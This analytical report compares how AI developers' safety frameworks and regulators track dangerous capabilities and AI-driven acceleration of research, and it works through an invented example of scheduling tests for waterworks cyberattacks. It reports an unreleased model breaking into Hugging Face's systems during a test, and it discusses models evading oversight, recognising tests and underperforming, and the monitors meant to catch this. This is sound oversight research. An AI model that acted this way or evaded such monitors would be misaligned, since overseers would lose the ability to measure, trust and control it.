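The best reason for the demotion is that the risks were hard to measure. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for its research categories. METR had published its first time-horizon analysis only a month earlier, and success on tidy software tasks is indirect evidence of whether a model could run an attack alone. That reason is much weaker now, because AISI's cyber ranges test long unsupervised attacks directly.

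The other criteria don't separate the two capabilities well. Both cause most of their harm through something else, and self-improvement arguably does worse on the last criterion. OpenAI may have thought that it could write a usable threshold for only one of them. In the critical commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the new version downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and warned that its own list of changes was incomplete.

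OpenAI's cyber category still includes autonomy. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tracking long-range autonomy separately would therefore add little for cyber, but would be more useful for harms that OpenAI has not listed.

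### The rewrite announced in August 2026

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

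The clearest change so far is in monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes software that checks the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of something worrying. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. The model that attacked Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

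"At least as capable as Sol" is a general threshold because it applies whether the training is about chemistry or spreadsheets. OpenAI has therefore, in practice, tied an expensive safeguard to general capability, although its list of tracked categories contains only domains and self-improvement. This seems sensible, because a rule based on overall capability will still cover a model whose cyber skills the company has misjudged, provided the company measures overall capability correctly.

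The tracked list doesn't appear to have changed. The September decision on Astra applied the framework from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a companion document for Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage, and training without live access to the internet. These measures change what OpenAI does about a capable model, but don't settle whether long-range autonomy will return to the list.

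### From an eight-hour task to the pace of progress

Anthropic also demoted autonomy, but for a different reason. It had concluded that autonomy at the levels it first considered was not dangerous enough to need new safeguards. Its first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication that triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint, which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to new safeguards.

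That may well have been right, but the checkpoint didn't stay useful for long. The 50% time horizons of leading models rose from about 40 minutes in December 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026, which suggests models went from below the checkpoint to above it in little more than a year.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for helping people with basic technical training and one for replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to carry out damaging sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research and development. Cyber offence has no threshold of its own, which is surprising after the events of 2026, but Anthropic can add it to its regular risk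 reports.

For the fourth threshold, Anthropic will for now test only AI research. It gives two reasons, which are that this field is easier to assess than energy or weapons development and that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop quickly. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions:

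1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
2. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, so that more acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, training compute grows threefold and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so Anthropic would need a gain of about 81-fold in a single year.

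This threshold applies to growth rather than level. In July, Anthropic changed it to exclude cases where progress is steady but would have slowed without AI. The company reasons that a steady trend doesn't suggest runaway acceleration has begun, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define. OpenAI has a similar clause at its Critical level for self-improvement, but its threshold is much higher. It requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

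Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to run ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish risk reports with outside review. It commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and include security strong enough to resist well-resourced states.

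### METR tests the threshold

Anthropic invited METR to assess how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR accepted no payment and published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

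Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

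In August, Anthropic said it had not crossed its threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

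These positions differ less than they seem to, because an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true value is above or below 2. The choice of method matters even more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

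The baseline is uncertain too. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement.

The second condition is even harder for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning about what caused the acceleration. Outsiders can dispute the 1.9, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted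 that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. He promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

His argument is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in this kind of threshold. The evidence that a company has crossed it also shows how to accelerate AI research, so the company will always have a defensible reason to keep that evidence private. Domain test scores have less of this problem, because a laboratory can publish that a model completed a cyber range without explaining how it trained the model.

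METR's earlier work shows that outside review can still help. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. In November, METR found that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

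### Why a growth threshold gives a late warning

Suppose a developer's index normally rises 10 points a year and the rate doubles on 1 January. By April, its best model will be only 2.5 points above the old trend. If individual models usually land two or three points either side of the trend, nobody could be sure anything had changed. After six months the gap is 5 points, which is easier to see, but by then the developer has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

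Outsiders would notice later still, because they see only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi traces a rise from Anthropic's estimates of at least 1.5 in one model's documentation and about 1.7 in another's to METR's estimate of 1.9. The last increase came from including unreleased models. With public models alone, thezvi argues, one could still make a case that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before.

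Researchers' output also has to rise a great deal before overall progress doubles. Cotra uses a simple model to show that if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. In Anthropic's example, compute still grows threefold in the year, so algorithms must contribute a 27-fold gain to reach a total gain of 81-fold. At the usual threefold gain per year, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

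Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' output. Tripling the rate then takes nine times the output. She gives a range of four to nine times, and suggests around ten today because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In the same model, if AI doubled every researcher's output, discovery would be about 1.4 times as fast. If discovery and compute growth each contribute half of normal progress, and compute growth stays the same, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. A monitor could therefore miss a large change in how research works, because the speedup would be almost impossible to detect within METR's range of estimates.

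Measuring researchers' output directly might therefore give an earlier warning, but nobody has a good way to do it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months before. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. The newer figure is close to Cotra's estimate, but that depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

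Anthropic's policy suggests a partial remedy of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same precautions. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was one such threshold. Its weakness was that it had only one level, which models passed within months.

### Enablers that threaten human control

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets critical capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also sets two separate levels for *instrumental reasoning*, an enabling capability that combines situational awareness with stealth, the ability to get around oversight.

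At the first level, a model has enough of both that, without extra measures, Google DeepMind could not rule out the model undermining human control. The proposed measure is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The second level is for models that could undermine control even with such a monitor. Google DeepMind was still researching how to handle these models.

An enabler can have a harm threshold, and situational awareness and stealth are examples. They can be dangerous without being applied to biology or cyber because the harm is loss of control itself, and there is an obvious first safeguard. In 2025, researchers at the company published sixteen tests for these abilities, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.

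A model good enough to reach the second level might also recognise the tests and underperform. These levels can therefore probably give a useful early warning at the first stage, but they become less reliable as the danger grows.

### Europe's list of ingredients

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

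The same appendix separately lists capabilities that can be sources of those risks. They include long-horizon planning, adaptively learning new tasks, using tools, operating autonomously, and reasoning about oneself, including knowing when one is being tested. These are nearly all the enablers measured in the previous sections. The list also has domain-specific entries for offensive cyber capabilities and for weapons.

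A developer that has signed the Code uses these capabilities to work out how a risk might arise. It then defines tiers of capability for each systemic risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. If a model's long-horizon planning jumped, the developer would have to consider how this changes the chance of, for example, an unsupervised cyberattack, though the jump would not break any rule by itself. Under the Code, developers should also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. Trends in enablers would be an obvious basis for that forecast.

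This arrangement fits the evidence well because it treats enablers as contributing factors whose importance depends on the harm. But it leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. The Code doesn't define how much planning ability is too much, so two companies could weigh the same result differently.

The AI Act uses one general measure as a legal threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This number does not measure ability in biology or cyber offence, but a developer knows it before training starts and can hardly dispute it afterwards. The threshold determines only who has to carry out the assessments, so misclassifying a model leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missed check, which is less serious than choosing the wrong safeguard.

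### Nine scales and no alarm

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, with the fifth roughly equal to human ability. The OECD put the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The indicators were designed to help governments plan for effects on work and education, so no level marks a danger threshold or triggers a response.

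The scales are too coarse for early warning. METR's time horizon can double several times while a model stays at level 3 for problem solving, and five levels are too few to estimate a growth rate. One scale also combines knowledge, learning and memory, abilities that diverged in 2026. No scale covers the use of software tools. The scales do cover social interaction and physical skill, which the safety frameworks largely omit, so a monitor could use them to check its own list for gaps.

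### What each result sets off

| Scheme and version | General enablers | Subject domains | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Long-range autonomy, for research only | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Pace of overall progress; autonomy and subterfuge | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research | For weapons, filters and access controls; for automated research, tighter security, logging and outside review |
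| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Instrumental reasoning, at two levels | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research | Security and release safeguards for domains; monitoring of written reasoning for the enabler |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Planning, learning, tool use and others, as sources of risk | Weapons, cyber, manipulation; also loss of control | Developer assesses the risk and must find it acceptable |
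| OECD's AI Capability Indicators (June 2025) | Nine scales of ability | None | None |

A domain result triggers safeguards against one kind of harm, such as a filter for questions about pathogens, while general measures tend to trigger precautions that cover everything a developer does. Anthropic's measure of the pace of progress triggers tighter security and outside review, OpenAI's "at least as capable as Sol" criterion triggers monitoring, and Europe's training-compute threshold determines which developers have to assess risks at all. Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning measure also fits this pattern, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works in any subject.

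The frameworks give three reasons for leaving enablers such as planning out of most thresholds. One is OpenAI's requirement that there be a route to severe harm. That requirement justifies not using a planning score to choose a biology filter, but enablers should still trigger some response, because tighter security and closer monitoring are useful whichever route the harm takes.

The second reason, that enablers are too hard to measure, was fair in early 2025. METR's results at Anthropic show that it still partly applies to the pace of progress, where reasonable analyses range from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. But subject domains are hard to measure too. Novices in the 2026 laboratory trial did far worse than written virology tests had led people to expect, yet developers continue to base safeguards on biology scores.

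Anthropic downgraded its autonomy threshold because it judged the level too low to be dangerous, which was probably correct in 2024. That judgment would have justified raising the threshold and keeping a series of checkpoints below it. Instead, the current policy has a single threshold, with no automatic response below it and its most demanding response above it. By the time anyone can establish that a developer has reached that threshold, progress may have been twice as fast for six months or more.

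## Setting up a two-level monitor: a worked example

Imagine a small public institute that can test every major model on general enablers but can afford only four domain batteries a year. It advises several ministries, each worried about a different kind of harm, and has to decide which domain to test and when. It could work in seven steps:

1. Name the decisions that the monitor serves and how long each would take to carry out.
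2. Choose a reference enabler and measure it in every major model.
3. Measure each domain once to find its gap from the reference.
4. Project a range of dates for the domain to reach the level that matters.
5. Set the date of the next domain test.
6. Compare the result with the forecast.
7. Revise the forecast, the gap and the next test date.

### From a decision to a retest date

The example domain is attacks on waterworks control systems, and all the numbers are invented. The responsible ministry can order water companies to cut remote access to their controls, which would take the companies four months. The institute's advisers think a serious attack would take a skilled person about eight hours, so the threshold is a 50% time horizon of eight hours in this domain.

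The preparation time matters as much as the threshold. If the companies could cut access in a week, the institute could wait until models were very close to the eight-hour threshold, but if they needed three years, the ministry should probably start now, whatever the battery's results.

The institute chooses long software tasks as its reference enabler because software has the longest record of time-horizon measurements and researchers have compared most other domains with it. The best model has a software time horizon of 20 hours. Models may soon outgrow any set of tasks that a small institute can afford to time people on, so the institute also follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a rise of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

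The first waterworks battery gives a horizon of 15 minutes, so the domain gap is 80. The five doublings left before the threshold would take 20 months at software's recent rate of one every four months. METR's nine-benchmark study found doubling times of two to six months in most domains, which would put the threshold 10 to 30 months away. The institute should publish the whole range. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers severe risks, likewise lets developers forecast when they will reach their next risk tier as a time range or a probability distribution.

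The institute plans to retest after five months, half the shortest estimate. Halving is only a rule of thumb, but it works here. The battery takes a month to run, so the result arrives at month 6, and even in the fastest case the companies still have the four months they need. A more general rule is to subtract the preparation time and the testing time from the shortest estimate (10 − 4 − 1 = 5). If the companies needed eight months, the retest would have to start after one month.

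### What the second measurement changes

At month 6, the four-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 42 minutes, but the battery measures two hours. That is three doublings instead of one and a half, so the domain is one and a half doublings ahead of the forecast.

Two doublings now remain. Before the test, the central forecast was 14 more months. It is now eight months if the domain returns to a four-month doubling time, or four months if it keeps its own new rate of one doubling every two months.

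The reference helps the institute distinguish two cases that it couldn't tell apart by tracking only waterworks. If the software horizon has grown as expected, to about 57 hours, the domain gap has shrunk from 80 to 28. Something, perhaps specialised training, has improved models at this kind of attack in particular, and the institute can leave its other domain forecasts as they are for now. If the software horizon has also grown eightfold, to 160 hours, the gap is still 80 and models have improved more generally. The institute should then bring forward its tests in the other domains too.

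### An alarm rule that allows for error

Under its alarm rule, the institute tells the ministry to start preparing when the shortest credible wait is no longer than the preparation time. The two-hour result just meets this condition, because the wait and the preparation time are both four months. But a measured time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the table varies the second measurement while assuming that the first was right.

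| True horizon at month 6 | Ahead of forecast | Wait at a 4-month doubling | Wait at the domain's own rate | What the ministry should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 doublings | 12 months | 9 months | Wait for another test |
| 2 hours | 1.5 doublings | 8 months | 4 months | Start preparing |
| 4 hours | 2.5 doublings | 4 months | 1.5 months | Start, though probably too late |

An error in the first measurement matters as well. If the true horizon was 30 minutes at the start and one hour at month 6, it has doubled only once and is half a doubling behind the forecast. If it rose from 7.5 minutes to four hours, it has doubled five times. The new doubling time could be anything from 1.2 to 6 months, so the institute shouldn't discard the four-month rate after one surprising result.

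An error that affects both measurements equally cancels out of the growth rate but not out of the wait. If the people who set the human times were twice as slow as they should have been, the wait at the domain's own rate is six months instead of four. (If the same people were equally slow in estimating the eight-hour attack, even this error cancels.)

The institute can reduce chance errors by testing again on fresh tasks. Averaging two equally good results would cut an error factor of 2 to about 1.6. But a second test takes another month, which the ministry may not have. The ministry could begin with cheap measures, such as having companies list their remote connections, while the institute checks the result.

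How sure the ministry needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If preparation costs €5 million and being caught unprepared would cost €100 million, preparation is worth starting once the chance of needing it exceeds 5%, provided it works. The institute should therefore report a probability as well as a date. It could also have allowed for error from the start. If it had considered that the true initial horizon might be 30 minutes, its shortest estimate would have been eight months and it would have scheduled a retest at month 3.

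### When a general result should trigger a domain test

The institute keeps measuring the reference enabler between domain tests. Suppose that at month 3 a new model reaches a software horizon of 80 hours, compared with about 34 expected from the trend. The model is 1.25 doublings ahead of the trend, or about six points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the domain gap is still a factor of 80, the waterworks horizon is already an hour. That is only an inference, but it is a good reason to start the battery immediately instead of waiting until month 5.

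A full doubling ahead of trend is a sensible trigger, because smaller surprises could easily be measurement error and the institute can run only four batteries a year. Other events can also justify a test. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers run quick evaluations at set points, defined by, for example, elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, and then assess a risk in more depth if the results warrant it. An outside institute can't see most of a developer's training, but it can respond to a better harness, a release of open weights, or a new version of a model under an old name. Open Philanthropy listed as an open question which improvements made after training should trigger a retest.

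*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines a tripwire as a capability that would call for strong and possibly costly safeguards. It pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could, in principle, run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the limit eval might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task of the same difficulty. Evaluators can then design cheaper tests of things a model would have to do to pass the limit eval. A model that fails a cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous capability, while one that passes needs a harder test to determine whether it has the capability.

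The waterworks monitor can use software tasks in this way only if a model that can't sustain a long software task also couldn't sustain the attack. That is plausible for a general-purpose agent but may be false for a specialised hacking tool.

Karnofsky's six tripwires are mostly about subject domains. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, two cover cyber operations, and the other two cover persuasion and AI research. He chose threats with at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He mentions general abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight only as possible additions, although he expects AI research to partly indicate general problem-solving. He presents the list as a starting point and doesn't analyze any one risk in detail. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president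 and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Other proposals add warning levels below the tripwire. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) suggests tracking "precursory capabilities", the steps that causally lead to a dangerous capability, and Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) presents this as a refinement of tripwires. For the waterworks, the institute might separately score whether a model can get from an office network to the control network and whether it understands the equipment there. The scores would show which step still stops models, but only on the route the institute had thought of. Google DeepMind (2025), a post updated in April 2026, also announces lower levels, called "tracked capability levels", in some domains. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* explains that they are for significant risks that may appear before a model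 reaches a critical level.

### How tripwires worked in practice

Anthropic has used tripwires since 2023 and has found them harder to apply than it expected. Anthropic (2026), the announcement of version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, says that some models had clearly approached a threshold but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

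So a cheap test saves money only while models fail it. Once they pass, the institute has to pay for the expensive test or act without knowing whether the danger is real. Anthropic took the second option in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, went further in a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the early vision of these policies overestimated how much capability tests would reveal, and that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". More than nine months after Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects developers to spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where they can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

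Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause development on its own. Karnofsky says in the post that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, lists this perverse incentive among the justifications for the new policy.

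A public institute doesn't lose sales when it raises an alarm, but ministries that would have to pay for the response can still put pressure on it. Small, affordable actions attached to several levels are therefore better than one drastic action attached to the highest. At a waterworks horizon of one hour, companies might list their remote connections, and at two hours they might start cutting them. Karnofsky's experience partly supports this. He credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with weapons, and thinks it worked because the target was ambitious but achievable.

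### Domains that need their own schedule

The institute can't rely on the reference enabler to trigger every domain test, partly because specialised training may improve a model's performance in a domain while hardly changing its software horizon. In domains where developers are likely to use such training, the institute should test on fixed dates, perhaps every three or four months, and whenever a developer releases a specialised model.

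Domains with a physical bottleneck need a different schedule. If models already provide enough biological knowledge but novices lack practical skill, another doubling of the software horizon may barely change what novices can do. A new service that lets customers run experiments remotely could help them substantially, even with last year's models. The institute should watch for changes in equipment and services as well as new models. It should also start laboratory trials on fixed dates, because a study that takes many months may finish too late if it starts only after a trigger occurs.

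A domain also needs its own schedule if attacks that usually fail could still do severe harm. The waterworks threshold assumes a 50% chance of success, but an attacker who can try many waterworks may accept 10%. With a success slope of 0.6, a model has a 10% chance on an eight-hour task when its 50% horizon is only 38 minutes. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every four months, it reaches 38 minutes after 1.3 doublings, or about five months, compared with 20 months to reach the 50% threshold. On the same curve, the model would succeed at about 5% of eight-hour tasks on the day of the first test.

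This calculation depends on the far end of the curve, where there is little data, so the institute should also test for rare successes directly. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 30 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 79% of the time. The attempts should cover many different eight-hour tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

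### Failures and their signs

The monitor itself can fail, and some of its failures look like real changes in AI progress.

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test is saturated | Models succeed on nearly all the longest tasks, and the upper error bound is far beyond them | Report "at least" this horizon and add longer tasks |
| The harness or token budget has changed | Old models also improve when the institute runs them again | Run one or two old models under both setups and correct the trend |
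| The domain has drifted from the reference | Two results in a row miss the forecast in the same direction | Measure the gap again and give the domain its own growth rate |
| The model recognises the test | Scores differ between more and less realistic versions, or are oddly low for a model with that software horizon | Treat the score as a lower bound and test in more realistic conditions |
| Staff explain warnings away | They order extra tests only after unwelcome results | Agree in advance when to repeat a test and how to combine the results |

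A larger token budget could by itself trigger the waterworks alarm. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, its cyber horizon rose 3.4-fold. If the institute had raised its budget similarly before the second test, with the same effect, the two-hour result would correspond to about 35 minutes under the old budget, slightly below the forecast. A fixed budget avoids this problem. But a low one understates what models can do, and AISI notes that a very high one can waste money on unproductive tokens. AISI keeps its low cap for the trend but allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, and thinks even more would probably help. A small institute could do the same on a smaller scale, with a fixed budget for every model and, at each domain test, a much larger one for the best model.

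Drift is harder to identify, because two results can miss in the same direction by chance. The relationship between general progress and danger may also change abruptly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) considers whether danger follows an S-shaped curve as general ability rises. If it does, a domain might stay far behind the reference for years and then catch up within a few months, so a steady gap in the past is only moderate evidence about the next test.

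Their mathematical model also helps with saturation. It places all dangers on one scale and assumes that tests detect a capability at some rate *r* for each unit of that scale. If *r* is constant and the best model has moved a distance Δ past a threshold, the chance that the tests have still missed the crossing is:

P(missed) = e^(−*r*Δ)

Tests below the threshold don't appear in this formula. They help evaluators follow a model's approach, but only tests above the threshold can confirm that it has crossed. In one of the paper's illustrations, an evaluator with fairly weak tests had less than a 10% chance of missing the crossing. The chance rose to 40% when there were almost no tests beyond a point slightly above the threshold. When nearly all the tests were high on the scale, evaluators had little idea how close the danger was until after the crossing.

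The model leaves out false alarms, and nobody knows the real value of *r* for a cyber or biology battery. Still, it gives the institute a practical reason to include tasks of one, two, four, 16 and 32 hours in a battery with an eight-hour threshold. If the longest task took eight hours, it could be hard to tell an AI model that had just reached the threshold from one far beyond it.
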